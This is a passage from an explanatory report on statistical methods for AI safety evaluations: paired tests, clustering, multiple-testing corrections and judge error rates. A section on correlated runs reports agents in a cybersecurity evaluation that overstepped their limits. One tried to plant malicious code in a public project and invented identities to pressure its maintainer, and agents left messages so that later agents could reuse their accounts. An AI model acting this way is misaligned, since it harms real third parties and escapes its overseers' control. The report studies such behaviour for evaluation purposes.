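So far, each model has had its own prompts. If evaluators give both models the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt, differences in prompt difficulty affect both models and can partly cancel out. Miller calls the resulting reduction in variance "free" and recommends this method wherever practical.

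The standard test for such paired results is McNemar's. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the old model fails, and *c* the number on which only the new one fails. The test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the two-sided 5% level. The statistic excludes prompts on which both models fail or neither does because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference between the two.

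When *b* + *c* is small, evaluators can use the exact version of the test. If the models are equally safe, each prompt on which they disagree is like a fair coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which only the new method succeeds on eight and only the old method succeeds on one. Nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time, so the difference is significant even though the two methods agreed on the other 11 tasks.

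When failures are rare, there are very few disagreements. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) did not test comparisons with fewer than five. Five is still too few for a two-sided exact test to reach significance at the 5% level. That takes at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, while a one-sided test takes at least five, also all in the same direction.

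The variance of the measured difference shows how much pairing can save. If *p*₁₂ is the probability that both models fail on the same prompt, the variance is

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2(*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)] / *n*.

The last term is the covariance. Two models that fail independently of each other fail together with probability *p*₁*p*₂, so the covariance is zero and pairing saves nothing. Pairing helps only to the extent that the models fail on the same prompts more often than this. If they tend to fail on different prompts, it makes the comparison less precise. For the fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the formula gives:

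| Share of the new model's failures that occur on prompts where the old one also fails | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (no more than chance) | 37,100 |
| 50% | 24,700 |
| 100% | 12,400 |

The last row is slightly optimistic, because only about six disagreements would be expected and an exact test needs about 13,400 prompts. Complete overlap is also unlikely when replies are sampled at random. Suppose that 1% of prompts are risky and the rest are safe. The old model fails on 10% of its replies to a risky prompt and the new one on 5%, which gives overall rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The same prompts are risky for both models, yet both fail on a given risky prompt only 0.5% of the time. With one reply per prompt, pairing therefore reduces the number of prompts needed by only 7%, from 37,100 to 34,600. Miller's "free" reduction is small for rare random failures unless evaluators also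 take several replies to each prompt.

### Runs that resemble one another

The calculations above assume that runs are independent, but test designers often write many prompts from one template, translate a prompt into several languages, or sample several replies to it. Runs in such a group, or cluster, tend to have similar outcomes, and the intra-cluster correlation *ρ* measures how similar. It is 0 if two runs from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 if all runs in a cluster have the same outcome.

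If each cluster has *m* runs and the correlation between runs in the same cluster is *ρ*, the variance of the measured failure rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent runs. This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. Kaur's example of 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 has a design effect of 3.4. Under these assumptions, 520 prompts are as informative as about 153 independent ones.

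Miller measured the effect of clustering in real test results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for clustering multiplied its standard error by 3.05, which implies a design effect of 9.3 and an effective sample size of about 1,030. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics questions, each translated into ten languages. Its standard error rose by a factor of 1.88, so its 2,500 questions had an effective sample size of about 710. Both tests measure ability, and the correlations may differ for harmful behaviour.

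Safety studies increasingly account for clustering. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests more often when the prompt suggests that they are being evaluated. It used 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, and its regressions clustered responses by original prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treated each prompt, its paraphrases and all replies to them as one cluster.

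A power calculation can go wrong if it counts the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned its sample size in pairs of runs and eventually collected 468 pairs per model by repeating each of 36 tasks 13 times. The final analysis treated the task as the independent unit, so its power depended on the 36 tasks, a number that no calculation had justified. The smallest change in correctness that the experiment could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

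Clustering also makes seeing no failures weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose evaluators test the model that fails in 10% of its replies to the risky 1% of prompts, sampling ten replies to each of 300 prompts. If all 3,000 runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5.0%, low enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. The actual chance is 14.1%, because the sample may include few or no risky prompts.

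The effective sample size does not give the right answer here either. The correlation is about 0.1, so the design effect is 1.89 and the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,590 independent runs. The chance of a clean result in that many independent runs is 20%, which is too high. Kaur calls this substitution a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model gives each prompt its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is the overall failure rate and whose spread is set by *ρ*. In this example, the model gives a 12% chance of a clean result, which is closer to the truth but not exact, because a beta distribution does not divide prompts into two sharp groups. Bowyer and colleagues also found that, in small clustered evaluations, only a Bayesian version of this model, and not Miller's clustered standard errors, produced intervals with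 the right coverage.

The choice of unit affects even a published count. Kaur uses the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. This is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate that matters in deployment is the rate per response, because users receive responses. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number could have been from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses.

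A set of 328 prompts would also be too small to support a claim that a newer model fails half as often as an older one. If the older model failed on eight prompts and the newer one on four, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.19.

### More prompts or more replies per prompt?

Evaluators with a fixed number of runs learn most about the overall failure rate by using each prompt once, unless the correlation *ρ* is zero. More replies per prompt increase the design effect, and the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by *ρ*. If *ρ* were 0.1, the three million replies per model that Angell and colleagues sampled would provide as much evidence about harmful requests in general as about 3,130 independent runs. They would still be very informative about the 313 requests in the test.

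Collecting several replies per prompt is worthwhile when prompts take a lot of work to write or check. If a new prompt takes as much work as *c* replies, the most efficient number of replies per prompt is √(*c*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. When *c* is 100, this is 30 replies if *ρ* is 0.1 and 10 if *ρ* is 0.5.

Miller derives the same trade-off by splitting the variance into two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts, and only more prompts can reduce it. The other comes from the randomness of each reply, and averaging *K* replies per prompt divides it by *K*. In Miller's example, in which every level of difficulty is equally common, two replies per prompt reduce the variance by a third, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For the model with 1% risky prompts, reply randomness makes up about 90% of the variance,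 so extra replies remain useful for longer. They also make pairing more effective, because averaging over several replies shows more clearly which prompts are risky for both models:

| Replies per prompt | Prompts needed, different for each model | Prompts needed, shared by both | Runs per model with shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,100 | 34,600 | 34,600 |
| 10 | 6,460 | 4,010 | 40,100 |
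| 100 | 3,400 | 950 | 95,200 |

Sampling ten replies per prompt reduces the number of shared prompts needed by almost nine-tenths and increases the number of runs by only 16%. The last row is less reliable, because 950 prompts would include only about ten risky ones, and a sample with five or fifteen would give quite different results. Miller also warns against reducing variance by lowering a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and could remove the rare failures that evaluators are looking for.

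### When one run affects the next

Runs can also be correlated because they influence one another. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

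If an analyst counted each action as if it came from a separate run, the comparison would be 17 of 43 against 2 of 35. Fisher's test would then give a one-sided p-value of 0.04%, which looks like overwhelming evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour. If the analyst counted runs instead, the comparison would be 9 of 43 against 1 of 35, and the p-value would be 1.7%, which is still significant but about 40 times as large.

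Even the runs were not independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and that later agents found and used them. The 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. AISI did not state in its announcement how many of the nine Mythos 5 runs were affected. If five of them had misbehaved only because of what an earlier agent left behind, excluding those five would change the comparison to 4 of 38 against 1 of 35 and raise the p-value to 21%.

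No standard correction fully solves this problem because the design effect assumes that clusters do not influence each other. Here, a single agent could affect every later run. Evaluators can prevent this by giving each agent a fresh environment that earlier agents cannot alter, but that was impossible here because the agents shared the public internet.

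## What changes when many behaviours are tested at once?

Suppose a developer tests whether each of 20 harmful behaviours is more common in a retrained model than in its predecessor. Assume again that the judge makes no mistakes. Even if nothing has changed, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, wrongly indicating that a behaviour has become more common. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% chance, the probability of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the probability of at least one is 64%. For 100 tests, Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give a probability of 99.4% in *Dealing with multiple testing*.

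The true figure is often lower when failures are rare, because Fisher's exact test is conservative. With 250 runs per model, its false-alarm rate was about 1%, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 behaviours. That is still too high for a developer who intends to treat every alarm as an established finding.

### Four corrections on one set of p-values

Statisticians call a set of tests considered together a family. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family. Here are invented p-values for five behaviours, with the cut-offs that three common corrections would apply at the 5% level:

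| Behaviour | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving weapon instructions | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Entering a system without permission | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Deceiving the user | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Deleting files | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Leaking private data | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

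Without a correction, the first four behaviours are significant. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the first behaviour remains significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because each unchanged behaviour has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm and these chances add up to at most 5% across five tests. The limit holds even if the tests are not independent.

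Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If that test is significant, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/4, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. Here it finds two behaviours, because the third p-value, 0.019, is above 0.05/3 (0.0167). The cut-offs can loosen because a behaviour that has really changed cannot produce a false alarm, so after one correct finding only four behaviours still can. If the first finding was wrong, the family-wise error has already occurred, and later mistakes don't add to it. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer behaviours.

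Simes' method tests a single combined hypothesis, that none of the five behaviours has become more common. Evaluators multiply each p-value by five, divide it by its rank, and take the smallest result, which here is 0.004 × 5/1 = 0.02. They can conclude that at least one behaviour has become more common, but not which. When several p-values are fairly small, Simes' method can detect an increase that Bonferroni misses. If the smallest p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.004, Bonferroni and Holm would detect no increase, while Simes would use the second-smallest, 0.012, to give 0.012 × 5/2 = 0.03. However, Simes' method requires the tests to be independent or to have a suitable kind of positive correlation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several dangerous capabilities at once. In a test for absence, rejecting Simes' combined hypothesis would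 show only that at least one capability is below the limit, which is much less than a regulator wants to know.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among positive findings. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/5, then accepts that finding and every one with a smaller p-value. It accepts three findings in the table. At a cut-off of 0.019, five unchanged behaviours would produce 5 × 0.019 = 0.095 false alarms on average, about 3% of three findings. Accepting the fourth behaviour as well would raise the estimate to 0.225 false alarms among four findings, or 5.6%, above the 5% limit. Like Simes' method, the standard version requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated.

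A 5% false discovery rate is better suited to choosing many behaviours for follow-up than to making firm claims about a few. With this method, whether a result is significant also depends on which other behaviours are tested. If the evaluators added five behaviours that they already knew had become much more common, the cut-off for deleting files would rise from 0.040 to 0.045 and the result would become significant, although the evidence about deleting files had not changed. Under Bonferroni, adding them would lower the cut-off to 0.005.

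The choice between these methods often matters less than the size of the evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated small evaluations with yes-or-no scores and measured how often each method detected the best system's advantage. Power was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg.

All the methods can be too strict when behaviours tend to occur in the same runs. Evaluators can allow for this by shuffling the model labels among the runs many times, keeping each run's full set of outcomes together, and recording the smallest p-value each time. *The MULTTEST Procedure*, part of the documentation for the SAS statistical software, notes that such resampling methods tend to be less strict because they account for correlations.

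### The price of a correction

Evaluators testing a single behaviour need 3,680 runs per model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. If they test 20 behaviours, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each from 5% to 0.25% and raises the one-sided critical value from 1.645 to 2.807. This increases the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 6.18 to 13.31, so detecting the same fall takes about 7,900 runs per model, as does detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

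When the 0.05 threshold is divided by 20 to account for testing 20 behaviours, the zero-failure test needs 5,989 clean runs instead of 2,995 to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. The number doubles because 0.05/20 happens to equal 0.05², so passing the stricter test is as hard as passing the original test twice in a row.

| Behaviours tested | Significance level for each | Runs per model to detect a halving from 1% | Clean runs to exclude 1 in 1,000 |
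|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3,680 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 1% | 5,970 | 4,603 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 7,920 | 5,989 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 10,200 | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 13,300 | 9,899 |

The number of runs needed in each set grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of behaviours. If one set of runs can reveal all 20 behaviours, these totals are enough. If each behaviour needs its own prompts, evaluators need 20 sets, and the zero-failure tests take about 120,000 runs, compared with 60,000 without the correction for multiple testing. Covering 20 behaviours separately therefore increases the number of runs far more than the correction, which only doubles it.

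Evaluators who apply the correction without adding runs lose power. With 3,680 runs per model, the chance of detecting the halving drops from 80% to 37%.

Large effects are more likely to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of harmful tool use by AI agents, planned 18 comparisons, three pairs of prompt conditions for each of six models. With a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0028, 16 of the 18 remained significant. The differences were 21 to 57 percentage points. Repeated runs of the same scenario threatened the results more than the number of comparisons did. When the analysis kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 stayed significant across 100 random selections.

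### When there are too few failures to be significant

When a test counts rare failures instead of comparing ordinary measurements, the number of failures limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose two models get equal numbers of runs and fail *k* times in total. If the models are equally safe, each failure is about equally likely to come from either, so the most extreme result, in which one model has all *k* failures, has a one-sided p-value of about 2⁻ᵏ. A single test with a 5% cut-off therefore needs at least five failures. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the cut-off to 0.25%. Eight failures give a p-value of 0.39%, so the evaluators need at least nine. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 9,000 runs on average to fail nine times, and the other model must not fail at all.

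Corrected tests on small samples often produce far fewer false alarms than the correction permits. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the family-wise error rate under Bonferroni correction was 0.2% with 15 yes-or-no items and 3.8% with 1,000, while the permitted limit was 5%.

In 1990, Tarone proposed correcting only for behaviours with enough failures to reach significance. A behaviour with only three failures in total cannot reach significance however they are split, so it cannot cause a false alarm. Evaluators divide the significance level by 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, they count the behaviours with enough failures to reach the resulting cut-off, and they stop once this count is no larger than the divisor.

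Suppose 14 of the 20 behaviours have at most four failures each, and the other six have 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12. Six behaviours could reach a cut-off of 0.05, four could reach both 0.025 and 0.0167, and only three could reach 0.0125, so the search stops at a divisor of four. Results of seven failures against none (p = 0.008) and eleven against one (p = 0.003) are now significant, though neither would be under Bonferroni. The family-wise error rate stays below 0.05 because only three behaviours can produce a false alarm, each with a probability of at most 0.0125.

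The evaluators must base the exclusions only on each behaviour's total number of failures across both models. Dropping behaviours because the two models' results look similar would invalidate the guarantee.

Bonferroni assumes that every test could produce a p-value as small as the one observed. In *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, Zhu and Guo (2017) instead add up each test's actual probability of doing so. Their example uses data adapted from a clinical safety study to compare nine types of skin reaction in groups of 600 and 650 patients. Bonferroni flagged none of the nine, Tarone's method flagged one (13 cases against 3), and their method flagged that one and a second (8 against 1). They also point out that a result can be significant at one level but not at a more lenient one under Tarone's method, a flaw that theirs avoids.

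In the simulations, the advantage became minimal once each group had more than about 50 patients per hypothesis tested. But the simulated event rates were 10% and 20%. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 fails only about four times in 3,680 runs, so the advantage should last to much larger samples.

### The claim decides whether to correct

A developer who declares a model safe only if it passes a separate test in each of 20 categories does not need to correct for multiple testing. Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate in that category is at or above the limit. A model that is unsafe in even one category must pass that category's test to be declared safe, so its chance of being declared safe is at most 5%. The other tests cannot raise that chance. This is the intersection-union principle, and it holds whether or not the tests are independent.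 Parker and Weir (2022), in *Multiple secondary outcome analyses*, make the same point about clinical trials that require every outcome to be significant.

The rule protects well against false certification but rejects many good models. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in every category has a 74% chance of passing one test that requires 2,995 clean runs, but only a 0.25% chance of passing 20 independent ones. As with a single test, the developer can reduce this error by using a longer test that allows some failures. Allowing three failures in about 7,750 runs per category raises the chance of passing all 20 to about 85% and keeps the 5% limit on false certification.

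Suppose the developer publishes a list of the categories that the model passed. Each entry is a separate claim. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 in all 20 categories, each category has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 2,995 runs, and the list has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong entry. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer needs 5,989 clean runs in each listed category. A claim that the model has become worse in at least one of 20 respects also needs a correction for multiple tests, because a single false alarm would make it wrong.

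### The case against correcting

Rothman (1990), an epidemiologist, argued against any correction for multiple tests in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct hypothesis, however many other tests a researcher runs. Corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. They also assume what Rothman called the universal null hypothesis, that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He objected that the purpose of research is to look for regularities in nature, and thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

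*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998) adds that a correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Parker and Weir give the example of a trial of more than 17,000 patients, in which people taking a common stomach medicine had more gut infections, with odds 1.33 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.75). The researchers had named infection as a safety outcome in advance, but they urged caution because they had not adjusted for multiple testing. Parker and Weir accept that a p-value of 0.04 was weak evidence, but they do not think that measuring other outcomes is a reason to take a safety signal less seriously.

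Andrew Frane answers the objection about the universal null hypothesis (that no behaviour has changed) by pointing out that Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. Evaluators can therefore use the correction without assuming that nothing has changed. It also limits the expected number of false positives, which is a stricter standard than limiting the chance of at least one.

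Rothman's point about missed effects is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the rate of exactly one of 20 behaviours has doubled from 0.5% to 1%, and evaluators have 3,680 runs per model for each behaviour. Without a correction, they can expect about 0.95 false alarms and have a 20% chance of missing the change. With the Bonferroni correction, they can expect 0.05 false alarms but have a 63% chance of missing it. The correction is worthwhile only if missing the change does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one evaluation in ten contains such a change, the break-even point rises to about 22 times. For a behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, a miss could easily do more harm than that.

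Greenland and Hofman (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*. They argue that Bonferroni suits only the rare cases where real effects are very unlikely and false positives are far worse than misses. But they call Rothman's advice unwise for large exploratory searches, where nobody can judge the effect of thousands of tests by intuition. They often prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together and pull each estimate towards those of related ones. Such a model could help when an AI evaluation tests 20 variants of one type of request, but it could also hide one variant that is much more dangerous than the rest.

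In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to studies of how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm. They consider missing a dangerous increase worse than a false alarm, and recommend at least 95% power, lenient corrections for multiple testing, and reporting both raw and corrected p-values. Comparing rates of 1% and 0.5% with 95% power takes about 6,440 runs per model without a correction and about 11,800 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 behaviours.

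When a test looks for harm, a false positive is a false alarm, so concern about missed harm favours a looser correction for multiple testing. The same concern favours a stricter correction when a test looks for the absence of harm, because a false positive then wrongly certifies that a behaviour is absent. A developer who wanted a favourable report would benefit from strict corrections on the alarms and none on the certifications. Greenland and Hofman advise asking who gains or loses from each recommendation in a dispute about corrections.

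### A lenient screen followed by fresh runs

Pawitan and Sjölander suggest treating discoveries as provisional until a further study confirms them, so that one dataset doesn't have to settle everything. AI evaluators can often run that further study more cheaply than epidemiologists, because they can run the model again.

Suppose the 20 behaviours each need their own prompts, and the rate of one has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. In the first stage, the evaluators test every behaviour at a 20% significance level with 2,680 runs per model, which gives a 90% chance of detecting the change. On average, about 4.7 behaviours advance to the second stage, and 3.8 of those are false alarms. The evaluators then collect about 7,750 fresh runs per model on each and apply a Bonferroni correction only for the number of behaviours that advanced. The overall power is about 80%, and the family-wise error rate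 of the confirmed findings is at most 5%. The two stages take about 90,000 runs per model, compared with 158,000 for a single corrected test of every behaviour.

This saving disappears if one set of runs can reveal all 20 behaviours. The two stages would then take about 10,400 runs per model, more than the 7,900 for a single stage.

The second stage needs fresh runs. The screen selects behaviours partly because chance made the difference between the models look large, and reusing the first stage's runs would carry that exaggeration into the confirmation. The fresh runs can use a different test from the original. Pawitan and Sjölander note that a finding in people becomes much more credible if an experiment in mice supports it. Similarly, evaluators might use a simulated agent task to confirm a suspicious result from chat prompts. A behaviour that does not pass the screen may still differ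 between the models, since the screen misses a doubling in rate one time in ten.

### Analyses that nobody counts

An evaluation of one behaviour can also contain many tests. Suppose a developer tries three judges, each of which scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which allows four cut-offs for harm. If the developer also looks at the results halfway through and at the end, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to obtain a favourable result. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. These analyses share most of their data, so the actual chance is well below that, but readers can't calculate it from the published result alone.

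A plan to test again can change whether a result is significant, even if the researcher never carries it out. In an example from Pawitan and Sjölander, a scientist collects 100 samples and gets a test statistic of 2.1, above the usual two-sided cut-off of 1.96. If the result had not been significant, he would have collected another 100 and tested again. With two chances to succeed, a cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive rate of about 8%. Keeping the rate at 5% requires a cut-off of 2.18, so the result of 2.1 is not significant.

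Choosing among judges creates a similar problem for methods that correct for a judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) limits the probability of certifying an unreliable model, but its guarantee covers only one judge and one limit on the failure rate. The paper also presents its method as a guide to selecting a judge, yet a developer who selects the judge on the same runs used for certification can no longer rely on the stated error probability. The developer can instead choose the judge and cut-off on separate runs and then leave them unchanged, or certify the model only if every candidate analysis supports certification. By the intersection-union principle, the second option needs no correction for multiple testing and protects against false certification as long as at least one of the analyses is valid.

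No purely mathematical rule determines which tests belong to one family. Pawitan and Sjölander observe that researchers could escape a correction by splitting their results into separate papers, and a developer could do the same with separate safety reports. Geneticists who search the whole genome use a strict cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each trait, but they do not usually tighten it when they study more traits. Drug regulators require companies to state their hypotheses and any corrections before a trial begins. An AI developer can do likewise and publish every analysis it ran, including those that found nothing, so that readers who disagree about how serious a missed harm is can apply their own correction.

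## What do labelling errors do to a measured failure rate?

So far we have assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. The judge in the running example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Those error rates would look good in most validation studies, but they would change almost every result in the previous sections.

### From the failure rate to the flag rate

A flagged run is either a failure that the judge caught or a harmless run that the judge got wrong. The first has a probability of *p* × TPR, where *p* is the failure rate and TPR the true positive rate. The second has a probability of (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Adding the two gives

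flag rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

Feng and colleagues use the same relation to convert a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01, or 1.09%. In 100,000 runs, the average counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
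| All runs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Evaluators who treated the flag rate as the failure rate would overstate the failure rate almost elevenfold. They would also see little change if the model became much safer. The flag rate would be 1.01% if the model failed 1 time in 10,000, and would still be 1% if it never failed.

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8.3%, mark real failures. This share, called the predictive value of a flag, is low even though the judge labels 99.0% of all runs correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is almost useless for assessing how well a judge detects rare failures.

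### Why most flags are wrong when failures are rare

A flag multiplies the odds that a run is a failure by TPR/FPR. For the judge in our running example this ratio is 90, which raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 11. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent behaviour, uses this relation to calculate how selective a predictor must be. If 1% of people will be violent, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct. If 1 in 1,000 runs is a failure, the ratio must be at least 999, so a judge that catches 90% of failures would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% or less.

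Real detectors can fall far short of this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined systems that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 1 in 1,000 runs were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

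The same detector's false positive rate was 11.8% on ordinary harmless runs, 21.8% on harmless runs in which an attack had failed, and 38.7% on harmless runs chosen because they were hard to classify. A judge's false positive rate therefore holds only for a stated mix of harmless runs, and it can change when evaluators move from test prompts to real traffic.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. Its 21 automated evaluators each check for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's safety. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, they raised 4,002 flags, of which an audit confirmed 24, or 0.6%. The company then rewrote the instructions so that evaluators flagged only clearer failures, chose a judge model for each task, and often required repeated judgements to agree. The new evaluators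 raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real.

Those 43 failures are about 1 in 1,200 of the roughly 52,000 judgements, close to the rate in the running example. The counts imply that the false positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%, just low enough to make half the flags correct. The comparison is inexact because the two audits used different procedures and the team tuned the evaluators on the same test cases. The stricter instructions also narrowed the definition of a failure. The new evaluators caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written to test them, but Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure how many moderate failures the evaluators missed.

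Repeated sampling makes false positives even more damaging. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request. If their judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, independently each time, it would flag 63% of requests at least once even if the model never complied. That is almost the share they reported for Qwen2.5-7B. False positives probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower the 63%, but the reported shares still depend on the judge's false positive rate, and most validation studies can't measure a rate that low.

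*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flags that humans confirmed.

### Missed failures and the zero-flag bound

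Suppose the judge never flags a harmless run but misses 10% of failures. A run produces a flag with probability *p* × TPR, and the chance of no flags in *n* runs is (1 − *p* × TPR)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the perfect-judge bound divided by TPR. For 520 runs without a flag, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% with a perfect judge to 0.64%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,328 runs instead of 2,995, or 5,990 if the judge catches only half of failures.

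This adjustment is small, but it requires an accurate true positive rate for the failures the model actually produces. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, its true positive rate for that kind is zero, and no number of unflagged runs can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs. A judge validated on obvious failures may have a high average true positive rate and still miss one kind of failure every time.

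False positives also make the bound hard to use. The running judge would flag about 33 of 3,328 runs from a model that never fails, so a test of that length would practically never end without a flag. Evaluators can have people check every flag and count only confirmed failures. If the checks are accurate, this removes the false positives but not the failures the judge missed, so the bound divided by TPR applies again.

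### How many more runs does a noisy judge require?

A comparison of two models suffers much more. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the difference between their flag rates is

(TPR − FPR) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the flag rates are 1.089% and 1.045%. The difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0445 percentage points, so its square falls by 21%. The variance grows fourteenfold because it depends on how often flags occur, and most flags come from harmless runs. In the earlier formula, these two changes raise the requirement from about 37,000 runs per model to about 659,000, assuming that evaluators know both error rates exactly. With only 37,100 runs per model, their power would fall from 80% to about 15%.

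The same calculation for other judges separates the effects of the two kinds of error:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that are real at 1 in 1,000 | Runs per model to detect a fall to 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 37,100 |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | 41,200 |
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 74,200 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90% | 47,300 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 47% | 102,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 8% | 659,000 |
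| 100% | 1% | 9% | 536,000 |

When one run in 1,000 is a failure, a judge that misses half of all failures but never flags a harmless run needs about a seventh as many runs as one that catches every failure but flags 1% of harmless runs. This is because the second judge produces about ten false flags for every real failure, while the first judge's misses only reduce the already small number of correct flags.

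Labelling errors matter much less when failures are common. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, evaluators need about 340 runs per model with perfect labels and 440 with the judge in our running example. A judge that works well on a benchmark where many replies are harmful can therefore be almost useless for measuring a rare failure.

The best cut-off for a judge depends on how its flags will be used. Evaluators who compare flag rates directly usually do better with a strict cut-off, which loses some true positives to remove false ones. If people will review every flag, a lenient cut-off is better, since reviewers can discard false positives but will never see the failures the judge missed.

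### Errors that depend on the model

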